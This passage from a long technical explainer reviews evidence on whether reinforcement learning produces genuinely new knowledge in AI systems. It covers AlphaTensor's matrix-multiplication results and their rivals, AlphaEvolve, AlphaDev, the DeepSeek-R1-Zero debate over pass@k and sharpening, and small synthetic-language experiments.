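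AlphaTensor still relied on a good deal of human input. Mathematicians had already worked out how to express matrix multiplication as a table, and the researchers limited the weights to whole numbers from −2 to 2. They also used a known symmetry. The problem can be written in many coordinate systems, and a solution in one can be converted into a solution in any other. AlphaTensor played in about 100,000 of these systems.

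### What AlphaTensor found

AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method. For other small matrix sizes, it matched the best known multiplication counts and in several cases improved on them. Some of these improvements hold only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1 and $1+1=0$.

| Matrices | Best known before | AlphaTensor, modulo 2 | AlphaTensor, ordinary arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
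| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 47 | 49 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | 80 | 76 | 76 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 98 | 96 | 98 |

Most of the attention went to AlphaTensor's methods for multiplying 4×4 matrices modulo 2 with 47 multiplications. Addition and subtraction are the same modulo 2, so more terms cancel, and a method that works there may fail with ordinary numbers. The researchers tried to convert their methods to ordinary numbers by giving each coefficient of 1 a plus or minus sign, but a solver proved that no choice of signs works. This leaves open whether a different 47-multiplication method exists for ordinary numbers.

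AlphaTensor found the 47-multiplication algorithm for 4×4 matrices only when it trained on several matrix sizes together. A version trained on 4×4 alone stopped at 49 multiplications. When the researchers gave a new copy the solutions to two smaller problems, 3×3 by 3×4 and 3×4 by 4×4, it quickly reached 47 again, but the solutions to just one of them were not enough. AlphaTensor thus seems to have built the record partly by recombining patterns it had learned from its own solutions to easier problems.

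In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor also found more than 14,000 different methods that use 49 multiplications. The only such methods known before applied Strassen's method twice. "Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning" proves that no change of coordinates or reordering turns any of the new methods into Strassen's, or into one another. If Strassen's method is the only known part, the new methods are not recombinations of it.

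AlphaTensor's large tables of weights are correct but hard to understand. One of its less famous results is easier to learn from. AlphaTensor looked for ways to multiply a list of $n$ numbers by a skew-symmetric matrix, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image. The researchers spotted a pattern in its solutions for small $n$, extended it to every $n$ and proved that it works. The resulting method takes $(n-1)(n+2)/2$ multiplications, which is 5,049 for $n=100$, where earlier methods needed roughly 10,000. People could use the idea on cases the program had never tried, which is the second condition for counting a surprising output as knowledge.

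When Fawzi and colleagues also rewarded speed on a particular chip, AlphaTensor found methods that used more additions than Strassen's but ran faster. On one of Google's chips, AlphaTensor's method was 10.3% faster than standard multiplication for matrices of size 8,192, compared with 6.6% for Strassen's method applied twice.

AlphaTensor's methods were not the fastest in theory. Used repeatedly, the 47-multiplication method takes about $N^{2.778}$ steps for large $N \times N$ matrices. In 2022, theorists already had methods with an exponent of about 2.373, though these had little practical use. OpenAI has since lowered the exponent to 9/4, a bound that Pass (2026) proved by explicit construction in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that a later OpenAI preprint gives 9/4 as the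 exact value.

### A shorter route to the same record

Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) broke AlphaTensor's 5×5 record within days. *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in Z_2^{5×5}* starts with AlphaTensor's method, which uses 96 multiplications, and rearranges it until one becomes unnecessary, leaving 95.

Their technique, which they later developed under the name flip graphs, needs no neural network. Suppose a method computes $xy$ and $xz$, where $x$ is a sum of entries from $A$, and $y$ and $z$ are sums of entries from $B$. It could compute $x(y+z)$ and $xz$ instead and recover $xy$ by subtraction. This still takes two multiplications, but after many such swaps, two products may share a factor and contribute to the same outputs in the same way, so one multiplication can replace both.

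For 4×4 matrices, Kauers and Moosbauer used the same technique to reduce the school method's 64 multiplications to 47 modulo 2, and their method is not equivalent to AlphaTensor's. Small algebraic steps from a textbook method were therefore enough to reach a count that nobody had achieved in fifty years. AlphaTensor's result was still new to humans and undoubtedly correct, but it was closer to known methods than its fame suggests.

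Kauers and Moosbauer had one advantage, since they knew that 47 multiplications were possible. Someone searching before October 2022 might have given up at 49. Their work shows that reinforcement learning was not necessary for the result, although it produced the result first. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) reports new records from a similar flip-graph search, including one for multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×10 matrix.

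### AlphaEvolve and the number 48

In May 2025, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) announced in *AlphaEvolve* a method for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. It uses 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve, also from DeepMind, is a different kind of system from AlphaTensor. It combines language models with evolutionary search:

1. The system picks earlier programs from a store and shows them to a language model along with their scores.
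2. The model proposes changes to the code.
3. An automatic test runs the new program and scores it.
4. Good programs go back into the store, where later rounds can build on them.

AlphaEvolve's language models were versions of Google's Gemini, and its loop selects among programs without retraining the models. The programs' scores are similar to rewards, but no policy learns from them. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication algorithm is therefore evidence of discovery by reinforcement learning only insofar as reinforcement learning helped train Gemini.

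AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method indirectly, by improving a numerical search procedure that then found the method. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it started from a minimal program and made 15 rounds of changes, for example to how the search chose its starting values and measured its errors. Some of those changes may have come from published techniques in the language models' training data, but the resulting method could still be new.

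How new it was depends on the exact claim. Novikov and colleagues called it the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting after 56 years. But Shmuel Winograd had published a method in the 1960s that also multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, as Fawzi and colleagues mention in a footnote. It uses the identity

$$x_1y_1 + x_2y_2 = (x_1+y_2)(x_2+y_1) - x_1x_2 - y_1y_2$$

Each of the 16 outputs needs two products like the one in brackets, which makes 32. The products $x_1x_2$ depend only on a row of $A$, so all the outputs in that row can share them. Similarly, the outputs in each column can share the products $y_1y_2$, which depend only on a column of $B$. The row and column products add 8 each, for a total of 48. The identity requires $y_2x_2 = x_2y_2$, which is true of numbers but usually false of blocks. AlphaEvolve's method works on blocks too, so unlike Winograd's,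 it can be applied repeatedly to large matrices.

Even with that condition, AlphaEvolve may not have been first. Dumas and colleagues note that someone had announced a similar result earlier. Their main contribution was a change of coordinates that replaces the complex numbers in AlphaEvolve's method with ordinary fractions, still using 48 multiplications. This helps in practice because multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications. The new version works in every kind of arithmetic except those where $1+1=0$, such as arithmetic modulo 2.

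The record for 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic is still 48 multiplications. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists 47 as an open problem in *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* and considers it unlikely that 48 is the minimum. Work on the 48-multiplication method has turned to its other operations, and Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026) give a version with 204 additions, subtractions and scalings in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*. For 5×5 matrices, researchers looking for symmetrical methods have reached 93 multiplications.

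Since 1976, the best known methods for multiplying 3×3 matrices have used 23 multiplications. Neither AlphaTensor nor anyone since has lowered that number, though nobody has proved that 22 is impossible. Here too, mathematicians now try to reduce the number of additions. Sidebottom (2026), in *51 Additions per Recursive Step for Rank-23 3×3 Matrix Multiplication*, removed one addition and checked the proof by computer.

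### AlphaDev's sorting routines

DeepMind used the single-player approach again in 2023 for sorting, which computers do trillions of times a day. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* describes AlphaDev, a program that builds short sorting routines one machine instruction at a time and is rewarded for routines that are correct and fast. In one case, the human-written code found the smallest of three numbers $A$, $B$ and $C$, although an earlier step had already ensured that $B$ was no larger than $C$. Comparing $A$ with $B$ was enough, so AlphaDev could remove one instruction. Critics replied that GPT-4, a general language model, could find the same improvement when shown the human code. If so, the improvement was easy to find from the existing code, even though the engineers who maintained it had missed it. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because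 asking GPT-4 to find a wasted instruction hints that there may be one, and AlphaDev had no such hint.

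## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

AlphaTensor started without any known multiplication method. But a language model has been trained on a large share of what people have written before reinforcement learning begins, so a skill it shows afterward may already have been in the base model. Much of the debate about this concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek presented in January 2025.

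### What DeepSeek claimed

DeepSeek's researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights. Developers usually train such a model on worked solutions before they apply reinforcement learning. The researchers skipped this step because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored. They gave the model a short instruction to write out its reasoning and then its answer, without advice on how to reason. The model earned a verifiable reward for correct mathematical answers and working programs, and another for following the required format.

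The best-known result is DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students with 30 problems that year. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *DeepSeek-R1*, reported that the model's share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The version published in Nature in September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives a final score of 77.9%. Both versions report 86.7% when the model answers each problem many times and only its most common answer counts. During training, the model's responses also grew from hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) to thousands.

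The preprint also claims that new behaviour appeared. Reflection on earlier steps and the exploration of other approaches "arise spontaneously", it states, and the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". The exhibit is a response from partway through training. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}} = x, \qquad a > 1$$

The model squares both sides twice and reaches a fourth-degree equation in $x$. Then it writes: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It copies out the original equation and again starts by squaring both sides. The published extract ends before the model reaches an answer. In it, the model goes back over its work but doesn't introduce a new idea, such as noticing that the fourth-degree equation is only quadratic in $a$.

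In January, DeepSeek wrote that the episode showed the potential of reinforcement learning to unlock "new levels of intelligence in artificial systems". In the September version, it toned this down to "higher levels of capabilities in LLMs" (large language models). Guo and colleagues also credit the base model, writing that pre-trained models "inherently have substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks".

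People have always checked their work, so this behaviour is not new to humans. The dispute is about whether it, and the problem-solving ability that came with it, were new to DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

### Scoring an answer against its group

DeepSeek trained the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, 16 in one of the company's runs. A checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$, in the simplest case 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then scores the answer relative to the group:

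$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $\text{std}(r)$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group vary. Training makes an answer's tokens more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and limits how far one update can move the model. Because the method compares each answer's reward with the group's average, it does not need a value network, which would typically be about as large as the model.

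| Right answers out of 16 | Score of a right answer | Score of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare correct answer. But if all 16 answers fail, each reward equals the average, every score is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call such a set of answers a zero-advantage group. If the model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each try, all 16 answers will fail about 98% of the time.

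Self-play does not have this difficulty. When AlphaGo Zero played itself, every game had a winner, so even a program that moved at random had something to learn from. A mathematical problem does not get easier for a weaker model. But a model that gets all 16 answers to a problem wrong may still get one right later, after enough training on easier problems.

GRPO may also explain part of the growth in response length, which many people read as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that a common form of the method divides each answer's contribution by its length. Suppose a wrong answer scores −0.58. If it has 1,000 tokens, each token is penalised by 0.00058, but if it has 4,000, each is penalised by only about 0.00015. Training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so wrong answers tend to grow longer. When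 the researchers removed the division, the model stopped producing ever longer wrong answers. Longer responses are therefore poor evidence of better reasoning unless accuracy rises with them, as it did for R1-Zero.

### Habits the base model already had

Other groups had suspected that models trained this way reflect on their reasoning because their base models already did. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, on 500 competition problems. It produced "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" without any reinforcement learning. On a question about Pascal's triangle, it broke off, wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again," then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first $n$ rows.

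DeepSeek's own counts fit with this. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent during training. The word "wait" was nearly absent at first and surged after about 8,000 steps. Reinforcement learning thus made reflection, which had been rare, common. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but Liu and colleagues found that its reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate.

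The base model may have picked up the habit from other AI systems. DeepSeek trained it on web pages and e-books, and the researchers acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They add that the training text contained a lot of mathematical reasoning, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select and strengthen. This is close to what critics call sharpening, which means making answers a model could already produce more likely without adding new ones.

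An experiment on smaller models gives causal evidence that the starting habits matter. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models of about three billion weights, Qwen and Llama, to play Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as $(30-25+3)\times 4$. Both models started with low scores. After identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

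Before training, Qwen was already much more likely than Llama to check results, abandon failing approaches, set intermediate goals and work backwards from the target. The researchers therefore gave Llama example solutions, written by another model, that showed these habits, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen, even when all the examples reached wrong answers, so it had not simply copied correct solutions. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left its score at 30–35%, so extra length alone did not help.

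When the examples displayed all four of these habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. It also changed how Qwen checked its attempts. Qwen began by writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", and later tried one combination after another without commenting on them. This differs slightly from the text it had learned from, though systematic trial and error is not a new idea.

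Venhoff and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use the reasoning it already has. Even so, the training would not be trivial, because knowing when to apply an idea is part of knowing it, as the chess concepts showed.

Some apparent gains from reinforcement learning only restore performance that the prompt had disrupted. Liu and colleagues gave a mathematical version of Qwen with seven billion weights the bare text of questions from five benchmarks, and it averaged 38.2%. When they added DeepSeek's instruction to the prompt, the average fell to 0.0%. A training run that started with that instruction could gain dozens of points just by undoing its effect. This is a problem for attempts to reproduce R1-Zero with Qwen, but less so for R1-Zero itself, because DeepSeek's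 base model answered questions more readily with the instruction than without it.

### Giving the base model more tries

Habits of speech say little about which problems a model can solve. For that, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of at least one success is

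$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 1\%$, the chance of at least one correct answer is 15% over 16 attempts and about 92% over 256. A model that nearly always fails a problem on one attempt will therefore probably solve it at least once in a few hundred.

A test with just two problems shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256:

| | Chance per try, problem A | Chance per try, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
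|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60% | 0.01% | 30% | 51% |

In this invented case training makes a single attempt thirty times as likely to succeed, but it nearly eliminates the solutions to problem B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, against versions that others had trained with verifiable rewards. The mathematical tests ranged from grade-school arithmetic to AIME. For programming and for problems with pictures, they compared models before and after reinforcement learning, but the starting models had already had some other training.

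At $k = 1$, the trained models scored higher than the base models in every comparison. As $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine percentage points at $k = 128$. Two trained models known for strong AIME results led their base models by nearly 30 points at $k = 1$ but fell behind as $k$ grew. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved almost every problem that the trained model solved.

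The researchers also followed one model through its training. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell steadily. The choice among six training algorithms made little difference. With each one, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so on this view, training left much of the base model's existing ability unused.

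Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning does not produce fundamentally new reasoning. They contrast it with distillation, in which a model learns by imitating the written reasoning of a stronger one. A distilled Qwen model clearly beat its base model at every value of $k$. Its teacher was DeepSeek-R1, a successor to R1-Zero that also owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that the student gained ability from its teacher, but not whether the teacher's training had created that ability or only strengthened what DeepSeek's base model could already do.

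Sharpening still matters in practice. Without a way to identify the right answer, a user gains little from 256 answers of which one is right. A single answer with a 60% chance of being right is much more useful.

### What "already in the base model" can mean

A language model calculates a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula that never gives zero. Every string of tokens therefore has some chance of appearing, including proofs that nobody has written. If "absent from the base model" meant zero probability, reinforcement learning could never add anything, whatever the experiments showed.

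Applied to Go, this standard implies that AlphaGo Zero's network already knew how to play its best games before it was trained, which is absurd. The untrained network played more or less at random, so every legal game had some tiny chance of occurring, including those games.

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an "astronomically large k", even picking tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution. They claim that base models succeed within a practical number of tries, 128 or 1,024. This claim is meaningful, but it depends on the number of tries allowed. A solution with a one in a million chance per try has a 0.03% chance of turning up in 256 tries, and one with a chance of one in $10^{30}$ has essentially none. Pass@256 will almost always count both as unsolved, although training could find the first far more easily.

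The sampling method also affects which strings a model can produce. Yue and colleagues followed the common practice of sampling only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. This experimental setting, rather than the model itself, gives many strings zero chance of appearing.

The researchers gave a second argument that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model. They measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens of a text. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is $1/0.9$, or about 1.11. On two AIME problems, the base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers was about as low as on the more predictable of its own answers.

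The small number of problems weakens this evidence, and so does the use of perplexity, which averages over all the tokens. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.9, and the probability of ten of them falls to 0.001. The perplexity rises only from 1.11 to 1.19, but the whole answer becomes about $10^{29}$ times less likely. If the important differences lie in a few decisive words, they will barely change the perplexity.

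### Correct answers from incorrect reasoning

Pass@k usually checks only the final answer, so a model can get credit for a correct number it reached by mistake. This becomes more likely with more tries. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would hit a given answer within 256 tries about 23% of the time. A model that can rule out some values would do better, even without solving the problem.

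If luck accounts for a larger share of base models' successes than of trained models' successes, the crossing curves exaggerate what base models can do. Cai and colleagues cite studies that found reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning when researchers grade the steps as well as the result.

Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand, choosing problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its tries. On the grade-school test, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, excluding one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. These results don't suggest that lucky guesses favour the base model, though the AIME sample is too small to rule that out. The programming results are better evidence, because the curves followed the same pattern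 and a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by chance.

### Longer training, rewards for variety, and a teacher

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. This may be consistent with Yue and colleagues, who leave open whether training on a larger scale would eventually surpass the base model. Longer training gives a model more chances to learn from problems that once produced only failures. But in the run that Yue and colleagues followed, pass@256 fell as training continued. Longer training is therefore not enough by itself, and it must also avoid discarding rare solutions.

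One way to keep them is to reward variety. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, gave each answer a larger bonus the more the network's activations for it differed from those for the other answers in its group. On AIME 2024, a Qwen model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 tries as one trained with ordinary GRPO did in 256. With the bonus, the trained model also no longer fell behind the original model at large $k$, and its answers were less probable under that original model. At least some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found therefore comes from the usual method, which rewards every correct answer equally, however often the model has produced it before.

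Cai and colleagues tried another remedy in June 2026. They gave each model 256 tries at every training problem and sorted the problems by how soon a correct answer appeared. Then they repeated the following steps three times:

1. They picked ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 tries and ten that it had not solved at all, choosing the most nearly solvable of those.
2. They trained the model to imitate a teacher's worked solutions to these twenty problems.
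3. They used ordinary GRPO on a wider range of problems, chosen so that enough of them would produce at least one success.
4. They measured again what the model could now solve.

Across five models and three math tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings.

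The result is impressive for so few worked solutions, but the title's claim that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base needs qualifying, because the new ideas could have come from the teacher, with reinforcement learning making them reliable. Gandhi and colleagues saw the same pattern when a few examples made Llama trainable with reinforcement learning. The teacher's role matters a great deal to whether a system can find what its data lack, because the teacher's solutions are data.

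### Borrowing a few of the trained model's words

The studies so far compare whole answers. In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues asked in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* which words in an answer account for the gain. They trained a Qwen base model with four billion weights using GRPO, and tested it before and after training on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They had removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 problems from the training set. Training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

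The two models wrote very differently. The trained one nearly always began "Alright, I have this problem" and used "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. To find out which differences mattered, the researchers changed how the base model generated its answers and measured how much of the gain each change recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{pass@1 with the change} - \text{pass@1 of base}}{\text{pass@1 of trained} - \text{pass@1 of base}}$$

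They first tried *power sampling*, a method that Karan and Du proposed in 2025 to improve a base model's reasoning without further training. It raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, here the fourth, and rescales the results. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Because there are too many possible answers to list, the method repeatedly rewrites parts of a response and randomly keeps or rejects each change, with odds that favour likelier text.

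On an easier set of 500 problems, power sampling recovered 17.7% of the gain. On AIME it gave no consistent improvement and was no better than always taking the most likely next token. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more responses got stuck in repetition. So reinforcement learning did something that this kind of sharpening did not. But it may still only strengthen correct answers that the base model already gave occasionally. The power sampling result does not rule this out, because power sampling favours answers that are likely under the base model, while reinforcement learning favours correct ones.

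Next, Zhang and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models. At each position, they compared the two models' top-ranked next tokens. If these matched, the hybrid sampled a token from the base model as usual. If they differed, which happened at about 4% of positions, it used the trained model's top-ranked token. The hybrid reached 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain (uncertainty range 77.0% to 108.6%). On the easier problems, the same method recovered at least 86% of the gain for each of three pairs of models.

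The hybrid's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so the four per cent taken from the trained model came to roughly 250 tokens per response. Each of those tokens also affects everything the base model writes afterwards. The hybrid's responses were almost as long as the trained model's and nearly twice as long as the base model's.

| What the researchers did | pass@1 on the 120 AIME problems |
|---|---|
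| Base model alone | 10.00% |
| Began every response with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| Same opening, and the base model's own favourite wherever the two disagreed | 14.74% |
| Hybrid, with the trained model's favourite wherever the two disagreed | 18.44% |
| Trained model alone | 19.32% |
| Forced "Wait" at fixed kinds of position | 4.48% |

Making the base model start with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The word contains no mathematics, so the base model must already have had the ability behind this part of the gain, which makes it the clearest case of reinforcement learning bringing out an existing ability. Perhaps "Alright" tends to introduce careful, step-by-step working in the text the model learned from.

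The later replacements added another 5.2 percentage points, more than half of the gain. In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Openings and pauses such as "Wait", together with the prefix "Re", made up only 2.6%, but some of them came at important points. For example, after the line "Total = 404 + 405 = 809", one response continued with "Wait" and a reminder to make sure nothing had been counted twice.

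Inserting "Wait" into the base model's responses by a fixed rule made them less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues inserted it each time the model started a new section heading directly after a formula, accuracy fell by more than half. When they inserted it wherever it was among the model's five most likely tokens, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. The trained model used the word almost as often and did well. This result fits Venhoff and colleagues' idea that training teaches a model *when* to reflect, but Zhang and colleagues tested only fixed rules, and a rule that picked better moments might have worked.

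### The hybrid overtakes both models

With more tries per problem, this base model also caught up with its trained version.

| Tries per problem | Base | Trained | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.26% | 19.77% | 18.98% |
| 16 | 31.02% | 39.41% | 41.69% |
| 64 | 43.29% | 51.85% | 54.73% |
| 128 | 52.50% | 57.10% | 60.96% |
| 256 | 61.64% | 61.40% | 67.50% |

With 256 tries, the base and trained models each solve about 74 of the 120 problems, while the hybrid solves 81. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is unlikely to be chance, with an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 11.0 percentage points. Its lead over the base model is less certain because the range, −0.3 to 10.7 points, includes zero. Results were similar for a larger Qwen model with eight billion weights, where the base version scored 68.3%, the trained version 66.8% and the hybrid 72.5%.

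The hybrid's advantage comes from combining the accurate trained model and the more varied base model within a response. When the researchers instead used the trained model for a random 92% of the responses and the base model for the rest, the mixture matched the hybrid's pass@1 but reached only 61.45% at 256 tries.

These results make the crossing curves harder to interpret. The trained model's word choices helped the base model solve more problems than the trained model could solve itself, so the tie at 256 tries does not show that training added only efficiency. Training had apparently taught the model useful choices but also made its answers less varied, and pass@256 measures only the combined effect.

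Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that reinforcement learning creates reasoning the base model could not have produced, because the hybrid differs from both models and a limited number of tries cannot reveal everything a model is able to write. They also do not claim that lost variety causes the trained model's lower coverage. The comparison gives each system the same number of tries, but the hybrid's better answers take more computing because it runs both models at every token.

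In a sense, both sides of the dispute could be right. Suppose the base model would make the trained model's choice 30% of the time at each of 240 points where the two models disagree. Each choice is well within the base model's range, but its chance of making all of them in one response is about $10^{-125}$. Such a response would combine familiar steps in a way that the base model would never reach by sampling. The base model does not need that particular response, because many other routes lead to the same answer. On AIME it evidently finds enough of them within 256 tries to match the trained model. Problems with very few routes to a solution would separate the two models better, but competition problems for high-school students probably have more.

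### From small open models to frontier systems

Yue and colleagues studied models with at most 32 billion weights, and Zhang and colleagues studied models with at most eight billion, while DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion. Scale could change the answer in either direction. A larger base model has more abilities for reinforcement learning to bring out, which would favour sharpening. In the Countdown experiments, Gandhi and colleagues found more of the useful habits in a Llama model with 70 billion weights than in the small one, though it still seldom backtracked. But a stronger model also solves harder problems at least occasionally, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce and could move the model further from its starting point.

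The training also differs from that of frontier systems. In most of these experiments, a model writes one response to a problem with a known answer, and Zhang and colleagues cut responses off at 8,192 tokens, a quarter of the limit DeepSeek used when testing its models. Frontier systems work as agents over many steps, running programs and reading the results, which can give them information that was in neither their training text nor their own guesses. Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack of such interaction may explain why they found no new reasoning, so their result should not count as a prediction about systems that have it.

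The evidence indicates that reinforcement learning greatly increased R1-Zero's accuracy, largely by making the base model's existing behaviors more frequent and better timed. It is still unclear whether R1-Zero also gained abilities that the base model lacked at any realistic number of attempts. DeepSeek has released the weights, so researchers could test this by running both models several hundred times on recent, difficult problems and checking the reasoning. But the test could not establish where an ability came from, because nobody knows everything in the base model's 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. To settle that, researchers need models small enough that they can control every training example.

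## Experiments in which everything the model was taught is known

Even if researchers could search all of a large model's training text, they might not be able to tell whether it already contained a method the model uses after reinforcement learning. The text could describe the method in different words or apply it to another subject.

Some researchers use artificial tasks, in which a program generates every example from a short list of rules. The researchers can then state exactly what the model has seen and check each step it writes. In the strictest experiments, they train a small model from scratch on such examples. In others, they teach an existing language model invented facts, such as what a function with a meaningless name does. These facts are certainly new to the model, but it keeps any general habits it learned from its original training text, such as working through nested brackets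 from the inside out.

### A language of twenty letters

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language with 20 letters. Each letter has one to three rules for expanding it into a longer string. For example, the rule q → nd allows the model to replace q with nd (an expansion) or nd with q (a contraction). No two rules produce the same string, so a string that matches a rule always contracts to the same letter.

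In pretraining, the model learned to predict chains of 5 to 50 steps, where each step applied one rule at one place. A program picked each step at random from those the rules allowed, so the chains were not worked solutions to problems.

Reinforcement learning then gave the model a goal. A program starts from a target letter and expands it repeatedly, and the model has to contract the resulting word back to that letter. In one of the researchers' examples the word is ndiq and the target is a:

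1. ndiq → qiq, because nd contracts to q
2. qiq → qs, because iq contracts to s
3. qs → a, because qs contracts to a

The reward is 1 if the last letter is the target and the lines have the right format, with each line starting from the string that ended the previous one, and 0 otherwise. It does not depend on whether the rules allow the steps.

The model has only 256 tokens for its answer. A solution made of single steps fits within that limit at difficulty level 1, but is one step too long at level 2, two steps too long at level 3, and so on up to level 5. The researchers trained the model on levels 1 to 3 and tested it on all five.

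The model has to skip lines to solve the harder problems, and it can do so legitimately in two ways. A *macro* merges consecutive steps, such as going straight from qiq to a. A *parallel contraction* makes independent steps at once, such as going from ndiq to qs. The reward would also accept cheating, such as a jump from ndi to a, which no series of contractions allows. Abdulsalam and colleagues call such steps spurious. Because they know every rule, they can use a program to sort every line the model writes into one of these types.

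### Shortcuts that no training example contained

With 1,024 tries per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 problems at level 1, three at level 2 and one at level 3. It solved none of the 32 problems at levels 4 and 5 in almost 33,000 tries, so its average chance of success per try at those levels was probably below one in 10,000. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at both levels within 16 tries.

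Early in training, successful solutions consisted mostly of single contractions, and the model got better at those. Macros began to spread after about 5,000 training steps and outnumbered single contractions by about step 12,500. Parallel contractions became common later still. The model found new macros fastest around step 10,000. By the end, most of the macros it used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, which shows that it was reusing shortcuts it had learned rather than finding them by chance each time.

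The pretraining text nearly contained these shortcuts. A chain that runs from qiq to qs to a includes both ends of the macro, so the model only has to leave out the middle, but no line of the text does this. During reinforcement learning, the model sampled only from the five most likely tokens at each point, so every shortcut it found was made of tokens that were already fairly likely when it sampled them. Training can thus reach a method far outside the base model's practical range by strengthening many small choices in turn, none of which was far out of range when the model made it.

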